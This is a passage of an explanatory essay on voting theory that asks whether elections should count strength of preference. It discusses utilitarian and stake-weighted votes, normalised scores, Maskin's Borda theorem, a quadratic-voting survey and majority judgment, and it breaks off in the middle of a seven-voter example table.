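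Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both benefit or neither does. In a second gamble, the coin decides which one of them benefits. Ann has a 50% chance of benefiting in either gamble, and so does Bob, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. If we set the value of neither benefiting at zero, half the value of both benefiting must equal half the value of Ann alone benefiting plus half the value of Bob alone benefiting. So the value of benefiting both is the sum of the values of benefiting each alone.

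Someone who cares about equality can reject the assumption about gambles. One gamble always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the other always leaves one of them with nothing. That difference might matter even if each person has the same chances in both. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi adds a requirement of equal treatment to make the weights equal, but that helps only if a unit of utility means the same for Ann and Bob. Whether anyone can establish this is a separate problem.

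Shentrup and Smith (2015), who favour score voting, argue that honest score voting would put utilitarianism into practice. Harsanyi's arguments support rated ballots less directly, because they concern which outcome is best, and a government could aim at that outcome without asking voters for scores. He suggests that the risk people will take to get something is one sign of how much they want it. He would give high priority to helping somebody study if they had risked their life escaping from a country that had barred them from university, but voters take no such risk when they choose a number on a ballot.

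### Stakes instead of feelings

An argument against equal votes need not depend on how strongly voters feel. In *Majority Rule Revisited*, Carey (1972) imagines five shipwrecked men on a raft who must decide whether to sail north or south. If they are equally well informed and the decision affects them all equally, he thinks majority rule is the best way to choose. But if one man is 75 and in very poor health and another is 21 and vigorous, he asks whether the younger man's vote should count for more. Carey thinks the best argument for majority rule rarely applies to government decisions, because they nearly always affect some people more than others. He recommends leaving decisions as far as possible to the people they affect about equally.

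Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They define a stake as how much the choice between the options affects a person's interests, understood as human flourishing and not just money. They say equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people the decision barely affects can overrule those whose lives depend on it. They also argue that people have more control over their own lives when they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. On this view, towns should run their own affairs because outsiders have little at stake in them.

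Angell and Huseby (2020) give an example in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three fail by 2 to 1. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass, and everybody gets the result that matters most to them.

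Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that weighted votes always agree with a measure of the total good. For each pair of options, they weight each person's vote by how much better one option is for that person than the other. The option with more weighted votes is then the one with the higher total. Weighting votes this way also prevents Condorcet cycles, as we can see by assigning utilities to three voters whose rankings form a cycle.

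| Voter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 13 |

With equal votes, each candidate loses to one of the others. With weighted votes, Y beats X by 10 to 9, because voter 2's preference for Y is worth 10 while the other two voters' preferences for X are worth 1 and 8. Y also beats Z by 16 to 10, and X beats Z by 10 to 5. Each margin is the difference between the two candidates' total scores, so the results can't form a cycle.

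Their theorem also allows the total to give priority to people who are badly off. One way is to add up the square roots of people's levels of well-being. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then counts for as much as raising someone from 9 to 16, although the first person gains three units and the second gains seven.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an official who knew everyone's stake would still need a vote to learn which option people prefer, because stakes show only how much the decision matters to them. A planner may know that a new road will change the lives of everybody on one street without knowing who wants it. Fixing the weights in advance also removes the reason to exaggerate. In a choice between two options, a voter with a weight of 2 does best by voting honestly, just as under ordinary majority rule. Such weights violate anonymity, one of May's conditions, because it matters who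 cast each ballot.

Voters who have more at stake in a decision often feel more strongly about it. In *Voting Squared*, an article on majority rule and its alternatives, a community must decide whether to pay for a park that would greatly benefit elderly people and families with young children. A bare majority has no strong views but would rather not spend the money. The minority probably has more at stake and stronger feelings.

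A tenant who has lost many battles with the council may have little energy left to oppose the demolition of his home, while another voter may be furious about how his neighbours worship. Weighting votes by feelings instead of stakes would favour the angry voter over the tenant. Brighouse and Fleurbaey state that feeling strongly is not enough to earn extra power. For Angell and Huseby, however, a person's stake depends partly on how important the affected interests are to that person, so strength of feeling has some influence on the weights.

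The argument from stakes therefore gives B's 40 supporters a weaker case than the utilitarian argument does. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that citizens have roughly comparable stakes in general elections, which makes equal votes acceptable there. B's supporters could claim extra weight only by showing that the choice of mayor would affect their lives more, and somebody would have to judge that claim. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to base the judgment on a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby object that citizens disagree about justice and should settle the disagreement by voting, so the weights should not be based on one side's answer. They also admit that collecting the information needed for their own version might be difficult and invade people's privacy.

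### The pizza example

Campaigners for rated ballots often defend them with a pizza example. Smith gives a version in *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting* and credits it to Lomax, another participant in the debate. Three friends must share one pizza with a single topping. Two prefer pepperoni but think mushroom is almost as good. The third, whose favourite is mushroom, is Jewish and can't eat pepperoni. Smith challenges defenders of majority rule to explain why the majority's first preference should win.

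Suppose the two pepperoni fans each score pepperoni 10 and mushroom 9, while the third friend scores pepperoni 0 and mushroom 10. Pepperoni wins a majority vote 2 to 1, but mushroom wins on total score, 28 to 20. Nearly everybody would choose mushroom. The example shows that the majority's favourite isn't always the best choice, but there are several possible reasons why.

To test whether strength of feeling is the reason to order mushroom, suppose the third friend is used to going without and says he honestly doesn't mind. Most people would still order mushroom, because his dinner is still at stake.

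He might instead have a right not to be left out, or a veto over food he can't eat. We can test this by adding more pepperoni fans with the same scores. With ten, the toppings tie at 100. With eleven, pepperoni wins by 110 to 109, and one person goes hungry so that eleven others can have a topping they like slightly better. Someone who still favors mushroom seems to believe in a right or a veto, which doesn't depend on how many people are on the other side. A utilitarian can reply that missing dinner is much worse than a ten-point scale can show. That would preserve the utilitarian case for mushroom, but it would also mean that the scores didn't measure the real utilities.

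A veto doesn't explain everything either. Suppose the two pepperoni fans are allergic to mushrooms. Each side could then veto the other's choice, but if the friends had to order one of the two pizzas, most people would choose the one that feeds two friends instead of one. So the size of the majority's loss matters as well as the size of the minority's. The utilitarian and stakes arguments both take this into account, while equal votes do not.

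The friends also have advantages that a city's voters don't. They know each other, and the third can refuse to pay for a pizza he can't eat. Once the other two hear about his diet, they will probably vote for mushroom, which would then win an ordinary majority vote 3 to 0 without a rated ballot. Strangers in a large electorate can't learn about one another's needs this way, which is a reason to put more information on the ballot. It is also a reason to doubt that information, because strangers can exaggerate without having to face one another afterward.

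### Fanatics, expensive tastes and quiet voters

A simple total of utilities puts no limit on one person's influence. If 60 voters would each gain 1 unit from A's victory and a single fanatic would gain 61 from B's, the fanatic outweighs all of them. Score voting limits this influence because, on Smith's ballot, a voter can put at most 99 points between two candidates, and any voter may use all 99. The fanatic then has about twice the effect of each of Smith's 51 mild supporters of X, who put 49 points between X and Y, and 99 times the effect of someone who puts 1 point between them. But the limit is the same whatever a voter's reasons for caring, so a voter who would lose her home can put no more points between the candidates than a voter who hates one candidate's accent.

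People with expensive tastes raise a similar difficulty. Suppose one group will be miserable unless the city builds an opera house, while another would be content with a cheap bus route. Adding up satisfaction rewards the people who are harder to please. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can avoid some of this by looking at how the decision affects people's lives instead of how disappointed they would be. Angell and Huseby discuss a related objection from the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who compare having many interests to having expensive tastes for voting power. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everybody the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby answer that you lose nothing if I have a say in a decision that doesn't affect you. This is a good answer when people vote on different matters, but in a mayoral election any extra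 weight for me reduces your share of the power.

Rich people might also gain influence if votes were weighted by stakes, because they own more that a decision could affect. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money may matter less to a billionaire than a small piece of land does to poor families whose way of life depends on it. They also give more importance to the autonomy of people who have little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

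Intense feelings can also be bigoted, as Schwartz objected. Harsanyi would leave malicious preferences out of the total, and Angell and Huseby would exclude interests in harming others. Neither exclusion works on a secret ballot, because a score of 0 looks the same whether it comes from bigotry or fear of eviction. A rated ballot can therefore give hatred more weight than a ballot that counts each voter once. Equal votes don't keep hatred out either, though, and a hostile majority can do harm without strong feelings.

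Both lukewarm and passionate voters may be wrong about what a candidate would do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope public discussion will correct factual mistakes before the vote. Rated ballots make the problem worse only if the people with the strongest feelings are also the worst informed. That could happen when a false rumour makes people angry, but people with a lot at stake also have more reason to find out the facts.

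Resigned voters are a more serious problem for counting feelings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raise the case of women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position, and they don't claim to have solved it. A woman who has learned to expect little may give two candidates nearly the same score, even though the result will greatly affect her life. Under majority rule her vote would count as much as anyone's, so measuring feelings would reduce her influence when it should be greatest. Weighting her vote by her stake in the result would help her only if she voted for her own interests, and it would require an official to decide that her life was going worse than she thought.

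### Rights or extra weight

Rights have an advantage over extra votes because they protect minorities of any size. A right to practise one's religion protects even a single believer, whereas a 1% minority can win on total utility only if its members care, on average, more than 99 times as much as the majority. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see such rights as an extreme case of their principle that power should be proportional to stakes, since the believer has nearly all the stake and should have nearly all the power. This explains why some decisions should never go to a vote, but it doesn't show that weighted votes would protect people better than a court would.

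Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a commentary on the book, argues that the minorities who benefit from institutional protection are rarely powerless and too often rich. This weakens the case for legislative vetoes more than the case for individual rights, which everyone has, at least on paper. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, defends federalism and similar limits on majorities without mentioning intensity. He argues from political equality that members of a minority that keeps losing don't have equal power, even if they have equal votes. That argument could help B's supporters if they lose every election, however mild their feelings.

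But nobody has a right to have their favourite candidate become mayor, so rights can't settle the 60–40 election. The writer Steve Randy Waldman thinks passion belongs in a legislature, where representatives can bargain over what matters most to each group. When one person must represent everybody, he fears that electing the most passionate group's candidate will quietly harm the rest. He compares this to a familiar problem in economics, where a policy helps a few people a lot and harms many people a little.

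Suppose a mayor's policy would give 10,000 people 50 units each and take 1 unit from each of the city's other 990,000 residents. The losses would total 990,000 units and the gains only 500,000. But an election that counts strength of support could miss those losses if the losers don't notice them, or if the ballot is too coarse to record them. On a five-star ballot, most of the 990,000 would probably give the mayor and a rival the same number of stars.

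## Can strength of support be compared between voters?

B is the utilitarian winner of the 60–40 election only if a unit means the same thing for every voter. Suppose instead that the gain an A supporter calls 1 unit is as large as the gain a B supporter calls 2. A then has the larger total, by 120 to 80, although every voter reports the same number as before. Anyone who wants to weigh strength of support needs a way to tell these two electorates apart.

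Score ballots raise the same difficulty, because a 7 on one ballot may not mean the same as a 7 on another. One voter gives a 7 only to candidates she would campaign for, while another gives it to anyone he wouldn't mind. Being equally generous to every candidate can't change the winner, since adding 2 points to every score on a ballot raises all the totals equally. But the winner can change depending on how far voters spread their scores. Someone who scores two candidates 7 and 5 gives the first a 2-point advantage, while someone with the same feelings who scores them 10 and 0 gives the first a 10-point advantage. Verbal grades such as "Good" may give voters more of a common language, but people can still disagree about what deserves one.

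### Choices as evidence of feelings

Lionel Robbins, a British economist, rejected the idea of measurable utility in 1932, and Arrow followed him when he built his theory of social choice on rankings alone. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, explains that rankings are attractive because they can be tested. If a voter says she prefers x to y, we can offer her the choice and see which one she takes, but no known experiment can check how strongly she prefers it.

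Maskin makes one exception, for attitudes to risk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from choices between gambles. For example, a voter's best candidate can be set at 1 and her worst at 0. If she finds getting the middle candidate for certain as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of her best candidate and a 40% chance of her worst, the middle candidate has a utility of 0.6. Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities of this kind.

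But a voter's choices between gambles depend on their attitude to risk as well as on how strongly they feel. Suppose two voters both feel that Y is exactly halfway between X and Z. One hates uncertainty and would give up a certain Y only for at least an 80% chance of X, with Z otherwise. The other enjoys a gamble and would accept a 40% chance. The method gives Y a utility of 0.8 for the first voter and 0.4 for the second, though they feel the same about it. Maskin adds that voters in an election choose between candidates, not lotteries, so it is doubtful that their attitudes to risk should affect who wins.

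Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, describe a more formal version of the objection, which the economist Amartya Sen raised in 1976 and Weymark later worked out. Choices between gambles show only which gambles a person prefers. Any numbers that rank the gambles in the same order describe those choices equally well, so we could square the utility of every gamble and still match the person's choices. If the squares measure well-being, Harsanyi's total adds up the square roots of people's well-being. That sum isn't utilitarian, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey used it to give priority to people who are badly off.

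### Giving every voter the same range

Relative utilitarianism avoids the search for a common unit by giving every voter the same range. Each voter's best candidate gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion to the voter's utilities. The candidate with the highest total wins. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over gambles. The main change to the conditions is that society's preferences may depend on how strongly people feel.

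Karni and Weymark arrive at the same method from Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves open how much weight each person gets. They measure strength of preference in probabilities. If a voter values moving from option q to option p as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, her strength of preference is 0.2. Karni and Weymark add the condition that when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options and everyone else is indifferent, the options are equally good for society. It follows that everyone gets equal weight.

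They judge on moral grounds that this is the right measure for social decisions, without claiming to have discovered how one person's feelings compare with another's. They accept that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They quote Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

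Suppose a tenant will lose her home if A wins, while her neighbour slightly prefers A's manner. On a scale that let us compare voters, she might score A at 0 and B at 100, and he might score A at 51 and B at 50. If we rescale each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, which economists call normalisation, hers become 0 and 1 and his become 1 and 0, so the two cancel out. With only two candidates, every voter who has a preference gives one candidate 1 and the other 0, so the totals are head counts and A wins the 60–40 election by 60 to 40.

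With a third candidate, voters who rank the candidates the same way can have different normalised utilities. Suppose C joins the race and every voter ranks C last. The table shows each voter's utilities on a common scale before the arrow and the normalised values after it.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 → 1 | 5 → 0.8 | 1 → 0 |
| 40 | 4 → 0.5 | 6 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| Normalised total | 80 | 88 | 0 |

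B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody likes C. The comparison with C shows that the 60 care little about the difference between A and B, but it can also mislead. If the 40 dread C and put C at −14 instead of 2, their normalised number for A rises to 0.9, which brings A's total to 96, and A wins. The 40 lose influence over the choice between A and B because they feel so strongly about C.

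Voters who use the full range of a score ballot rescale their preferences to fit the candidates running. In Smith's example, every voter gave 99 to one candidate and 0 to another, and Y won. If Z withdrew and X's 51 supporters rescaled their scores to the full range, they would give X 99 and Y 0, and X would win.

### Arrow's independence condition

Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids results that change in this way. It requires society's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B, not on where anyone places C. Dasgupta and Maskin's condition about a loser's withdrawal is closely related.

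Independence is one of four conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered methods that turn voters' rankings into a ranking of all the candidates, so that society has a second choice if the first is unavailable. The other three conditions are that the method should work for every possible set of rankings, put x above y if every voter does, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result. With three or more candidates, no method can meet all four conditions.

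Voters in Arrow's framework submit only rankings, so they can't report how strongly they feel. Independence also rules out inferring it from the rankings. The rankings x, z, y and x, y, z both put x above y, so a method that satisfies independence must treat them alike when it compares x with y. Dhillon and Mertens open their paper with a quotation saying that evidence that somebody strongly prefers one option to another comes from comparing both with other options, so a method that uses this evidence has to violate independence.

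A supporter of rated ballots therefore faces an awkward choice. Taking scores at face value satisfies independence but assumes that voters already use the same scale. Normalising the scores imposes a common scale, but then adding or removing a losing candidate can change the winner.

People value independence mainly because it prevents spoilers. In Maskin's example, based on the 2016 Republican presidential primaries, 40% of voters rank Donald Trump first, John Kasich second and Marco Rubio third. Another 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins a plurality vote with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved him from first place to last, Kasich would win with 60%. No voter's preference between Trump and Kasich would have changed, so a method that satisfies independence must rank the two the same way in both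 cases.

### Maskin's theorem

Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is stricter than necessary to stop spoilers. He compares two electorates under the Borda count, which gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| 45% of voters | 55% of voters | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | 245 | 210 | 145 | x |
| x, y, z | y, x, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y |

In both electorates, 55% of voters prefer y to x. The Borda count elects x in the first and y in the second, which violates independence. But z is not a spoiler here, because nobody ranks it first, so it can't take first-place votes from y. The electorates differ in where the other 45% rank z. Maskin argues that these voters' preference for x over y is probably stronger when they rank z between the two.

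His argument imagines an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates. Suppose a voter's utilities for the three are 10, 6 and 1, and the observer doesn't know which number belongs to which candidate. If the voter ranks z in the middle, x and y must have the 10 and the 1, a gap of 9. If z is last, they have the 10 and the 6, a gap of 4. If z is first, they have the 6 and the 1, a gap of 5. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap is largest when z is in the middle, so it is also largest on average when the numbers are uncertain. The observer can't tell whether the gap is larger with z first or last, since that depends on the numbers. With 10, 5 and 1, it would be 5 with z last and 4 with z first.

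Maskin therefore replaces independence with a weaker condition. If each voter ranks x and y in the same order in two elections, and places the same number of candidates between them in both, then society must rank x and y the same way in both. *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin 2020) proposed an earlier version that depended on which candidates each voter placed between x and y, while the later one depends only on how many.

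The new condition lets the result differ between the electorates in the table, because 45% of voters in one rank z between x and y, while none do in the other. It still rules out the spoiler in the Republican example, where no voter ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich, so plurality fails the condition. Instant runoff fails it too. If Rubio's group were 35% of the voters and Kasich's 25%, Kasich would be eliminated and Trump would beat Rubio. But if Rubio's supporters then moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win outright.

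According to the theorem, the Borda count is the only method that satisfies the modified condition and six others. Maskin shows that all seven conditions are needed, because for each one, some other method violates it but satisfies the rest.

| Condition | What it requires | Method that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method ranks the candidates whatever the voters' preferences | Head-to-head majority voting, which can produce a cycle |
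| Modified independence | Only the order of x and y and the number of candidates between them matter | Instant runoff |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if voters exchange ballots | A Borda count that gives some voters more weight |
| Neutrality | The method treats all candidates alike | A Borda count with bonus points for one candidate |
| Positive responsiveness | Rising against a rival on somebody's ballot never hurts a candidate, and it breaks a tie | Declaring every election a tie |
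| Ranking consistency | If separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking, without ties, its top candidate also wins when the groups vote together | A method for three candidates by the mathematician Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | Roughly, where x's lead over y turns into a deficit, the two must tie | A Borda count that settles certain exact ties differently |

A special case shows where Borda's points come from. Suppose a third of voters rank the candidates x, y, z, a third y, z, x and a third z, x, y. If the method put x above y, we could rename x as y, y as z and z as x, and neutrality would put y above z. Renaming again would put z above x. Each renaming only shuffles the three groups, so by anonymity all three results apply to the same electorate. They form a circle, so the method must declare x and y tied.

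In that electorate, two-thirds of voters put x one place above y, and one-third put y two places above x. By the modified condition, the method's comparison of x and y depends on nothing else in the ballots. So one voter with a two-place preference balances two voters with one-place preferences, just as in the Borda count. Positive responsiveness then makes x win if the first group is larger than two-thirds, and y win if it is smaller. The rest of the proof uses ranking consistency and continuity to build other electorates from balanced ones like this.

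In Maskin's example, the 45% who put x two places above y count double, so they outweigh the other 55% by 90 to 55. None of the conditions involves comparing one voter's feelings with another's. The two-to-one weight follows from treating all voters alike and all candidates alike. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan object to this kind of result. They call the utilities that such point systems assign arbitrary because they depend only on a candidate's rank and are the same for every voter.

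*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) tests how much the theorem depends on its details. It finds that with three candidates, methods other than Borda can satisfy the modified condition and the most familiar requirements. Maskin cites one that splits the Borda margin into two parts and weights them slightly differently. Suppose 40% of voters put x two places above y, 14% put x one place above y, and 46% put y two places above x. Borda gives x 80 + 14 = 94 points against 92 for y, so x leads by 2. Gendler's method multiplies the 80 by 6.4 and the remaining deficit of 92 − 14 = 78 by 6.6, so y leads by 514.8 to 512. Ranking consistency is the condition that excludes this method.

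With four or more candidates, the exceptions disappear. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that with any finite number of voters, only the Borda count, its reverse and a permanent tie satisfy unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality. The Pareto condition eliminates the last two. Maskin had assumed a continuous mass of voters, so that exact ties always exist, and he asked whether his result would hold for real electorates. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite electorates by replacing continuity with a requirement that a small change in voters' preferences should not have an outsized effect on the outcome.

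### What a ranking cannot reveal

With two candidates, none can be ranked between them, so the modified condition is the same as Arrow's, and Maskin's theorem reduces to May's. A wins the 60–40 election, and the rankings provide no evidence that B's supporters care more.

With three candidates, the inference depends on the observer having no reason to treat them differently. Maskin defends this assumption by arguing that a society usually chooses its voting method long before it knows who will run. But parties choose candidates after they know the method. Suppose x and y are the only candidates, and y leads by 55 to 45. The party behind x could nominate z, a near copy of x whom everybody likes slightly less. Its supporters would rank x, z, y, the others would rank y, x, z, and the Borda count would elect x. The 45% would appear to have a strong preference for x over y, although they had only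 ranked two similar politicians together. The modified condition stops a similar candidate from splitting the vote, but under the Borda count such a candidate can help the one it resembles.

The inference is also about averages. With utilities of 10, 6 and 1, the gap between x and y is 9 when z is in the middle, and 4 or 5 otherwise. The two smaller gaps always add up to the large one, so on average they are half of it, which agrees with Borda's exchange rate. A particular group of voters may differ greatly from the average. Suppose that in Maskin's example the 55% put y at 10, x at 1 and z at 0, while the 45% put x at 10, z at 1 and y at 0. For every 100 voters, electing y instead of x would give the majority a total gain of 55 × 9 = 495 and the minority a total loss of 45 × 10 = 450. The majority's favourite is therefore also the utilitarian winner, but the Borda count elects x.

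Even if the average held exactly, it would only let us compare a voter's likely feelings under one ranking with the same voter's likely feelings under another. To compare the 45% with the 55%, we have to assume that both groups' feelings have the same typical size. Maskin gets that comparison from anonymity, much as Karni and Weymark get theirs from a condition of equal treatment.

### Measuring intensity in surveys

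Survey researchers usually ask people directly how strongly they feel. Respondents don't have to prioritize, so they can say they care a great deal about every question, and loyal party supporters may choose the strongest answer simply because their party expects it. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether people give more informative answers when they have a limited budget of votes.

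They surveyed 3,551 American adults in October 2018 about ten policies, including gun control, a wall on the Mexican border, abortion and a $15 minimum wage. Each person answered in one of three formats, chosen at random:

- On the ordinary agree/disagree scale, known as a Likert scale, respondents said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
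- The importance format added a question about how important each issue was to the respondent personally, on a five-point scale. The researchers multiplied the two answers.
- In the quadratic format, respondents had 100 credits with which to buy votes for or against the ten policies. One vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on.

The researchers then measured behavior. Respondents could choose to give part of a $100 prize, if they won it in a lottery, to a group on either side of the gun control or immigration debate. Rules on research funding later prevented the donations, so the winners kept all their money, but respondents didn't know this when they chose. Four months later, 1,569 of them returned and could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They also decided how much money to give to a stranger, learned that the stranger had supported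 immigration and opposed gun control, and could then change the amount.

For each format, the researchers measured how much behaviour differed between people at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows how much larger this difference was than on the ordinary scale, in standard deviations of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Quadratic format | Importance format |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 | 0.20 |
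| Donation on immigration | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Length of letter on minimum wage | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Money taken back from the stranger, in dollars | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Money taken back, as a share of the gift | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The quadratic format did clearly better on gun control, where 0.59 standard deviations is about $20 in donations. Cavaillé and her co-authors call its advantage the most consistent overall, but the format made no difference on the minimum wage, and the result for dollars taken back is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Its advantage over the importance format is clear for gun donations but not for immigration.

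Part of the advantage may also come from comparing the ends of the scales. On gun control, many people chose the strongest answer on the ordinary scale, whereas answers in the quadratic format did not bunch at the end, so the people at the ends of the quadratic scale are more unusual. The researchers found that the noise in the answers grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

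Self-interest was also easier to see in the quadratic format. On the ordinary scale, nearly everybody strongly supported equal pay for women and men. In the quadratic format, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they cast in favour. People who had young children or planned to have them also cast more votes for paid parental leave. The votes therefore seem to reflect how much the policies mattered to people.

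Respondents using the quadratic format had to watch a 90-second video explaining it, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% in the other formats. Some people may find the format too demanding and answer carelessly. Others may run short of credits and cut votes at random.

Cavaillé and colleagues also question whether we can assume that two respondents who each spend 9 credits supporting the same policy care about it equally. The budget works much like normalisation. Someone who cares desperately about all ten policies gets the same 100 credits as someone who cares mildly about all ten, so three votes may express a much stronger feeling from one than from the other. The choice of policies matters too, just as C's entry mattered in the 60–40 election. The researchers don't know how the answers would have changed if the list had included, say, a wealth tax.

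Credits show which policies matter most to each respondent, because credits spent on one policy can't be spent on another. In a mayoral election with two candidates and no other use for the credits, the majority of 60 and the minority of 40 could all spend every credit they had, however strongly they felt.

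## Can voters' grades be used without adding them up?

Scores on a 99-point scale and normalised utilities are both added up, which requires a unit that means the same on every ballot. Majority judgment avoids adding by having voters grade each candidate in words and using only the order of the grades, so nobody has to decide how much better "Excellent" is than "Good". Balinski and Laraki, who developed the method, offer it in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (2017) as a possible solution to Dahl's problem of the passionate minority.

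### How the count works

Voters answer a specific question on the ballot, such as what kind of president each candidate would make. They choose one answer per candidate from a fixed list, for example Outstanding, Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject. They may give several candidates the same grade, and they don't have to give anyone the top grade.

A candidate's majority grade is the median of the grades voters give. One majority of voters thinks the candidate deserves at least that grade, and another thinks the candidate deserves at most that grade. *Majority Measures* (Balinski and Laraki, 2015) illustrates this with a Harris poll that asked Americans whether President Obama's handling of the economy was excellent, pretty good, only fair or poor.

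| Poll | Better than "Only fair" | "Only fair" | Worse than "Only fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| 2011 | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| 2013 | 33% | 26% | 41% |

In 2009, 77% of respondents said "Only fair" or better and 53% said "Only fair" or worse, so "Only fair" was the majority grade. It was the majority grade in the other two years as well.

Balinski and Laraki rank records with the same majority grade by a rule they call the majority gauge. For each year, it uses the share of voters who gave a grade above the majority grade and the share who gave one below it. When we compare two years, the largest of the four shares decides. Between 2009 and 2011, the largest is the 47% above the majority grade in 2009, so 2009 ranks higher. Between 2011 and 2013, the largest is the 41% below the majority grade in 2013, so 2013 ranks lower. Small juries use a finer version, which discards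 equal numbers of the highest and lowest grades and compares the grades left in the middle.

### The objection to adding points

Balinski and Laraki argue that adding grades makes sense only if every step on the scale is worth the same. Diving judges score from 0 to 10 in half points, but the steps aren't equal, because a diver can raise a 5 to a 5½ much more easily than a 9½ to a 10. Danish schools mark on an uneven scale of 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0, whose designers used past results to make the steps comparable. Score voting has no such basis for adding grades, because nobody tells voters what a 70 means.

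The choice of numbers can change the winner. *Majority Measures* has an example like this one, with 100 voters:

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Very Good | Poor |
| 18 | Very Good | Good |
| 22 | Good | Good |
| 14 | Good | Very Good |
| 24 | Poor | Very Good |

If Very Good is worth 10 points, Good 7 and Poor 2, B wins 704 to 700. If Good is worth 5 instead, A wins 628 to 624. Under majority judgment, both candidates have a majority grade of Good, so the tie is broken by comparing the shares of voters who grade each candidate above or below Good. The largest of these four shares is the 40 voters who grade A above Good, so A wins whatever numbers we attach to the grades.

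Supporters of score voting can reply that voters choose the numbers themselves, so a voter who thinks "Good" is close to "Very Good" can give them similar scores. Majority judgment also depends on voters using the words in the same way. Balinski and Laraki point to an experiment in Orsay, near Paris, where voters in three precincts used the grades in similar proportions. That is weak evidence, because the proportions would also match if every precinct had the same mix of strict and lenient graders. But Balinski and Laraki are right that rankings are no clearer, since one voter may consider their first choice excellent and another may consider theirs merely tolerable.

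### A majority's favourite with worse grades

Balinski and Laraki think majority rule can go wrong even with two candidates. Suppose 100 voters grade the candidates from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |

Candidate A beats candidate B in a majority vote, 60 to 40. But B gets more top grades than A, 40 to 35, and fewer bottom grades, 25 to 40. Balinski and Laraki say that B's grades dominate A's, and they call it a "domination paradox" when the majority elects the dominated candidate.

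B would win on points here under any scale that gives more points to a better grade. B also wins under majority judgment. Both candidates have a majority grade of 1, and the two largest groups, the 40 voters who grade B above 1 and the 40 who grade A below 1, both count in B's favour.

In a similar example, *Majority Measures* considers every way of matching one candidate's grades with the other's in which no voter gives both the same grade. If all these matchings are equally likely, the majority elects the dominated candidate five times out of twelve. But voters who admire a left-wing candidate usually dislike the right-wing rival, which makes the paradox less likely than it would be under random matching. Balinski and Laraki construct a dramatic case from French poll results, but they call its arrangement of grades unrealistic.

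A defender of majority rule can also reject the comparison between the 40 voters who gave B a 2 and the 35 who gave A a 2, because these are different people and 60 of the 100 voters still prefer A.

### When a passionate minority wins

In this example, 60 voters prefer A by one grade and 40 prefer B by two, so B's win under majority judgment is a win for a passionate minority. Balinski and Laraki vary the sizes of the three groups. If the minority is larger than each of the two groups that make up the majority, B's grades dominate A's and B wins. If the minority is smaller than both, A's grades dominate and A wins.

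They write that either candidate can win in the cases between, but their tie-break elects A except in exact ties. With groups of 45, 20 and 35, both majority grades are 1, and the largest share is the 45 voters who grade A above 1, so A wins. Adding up the grades would elect B by 115 to 110. To win, the minority in this example needs more than a third of the votes and a majority split into two groups smaller than itself.

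Balinski and Laraki's example with seven voters shows why the split matters.

| Voter | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fair |
| 2 | Very Good | Good |
| 3 | Fair | Poor |
| 4 | Poor | To Reject |
| 5 | Fair | Excellent |
| 6 | Poor | Very Good |
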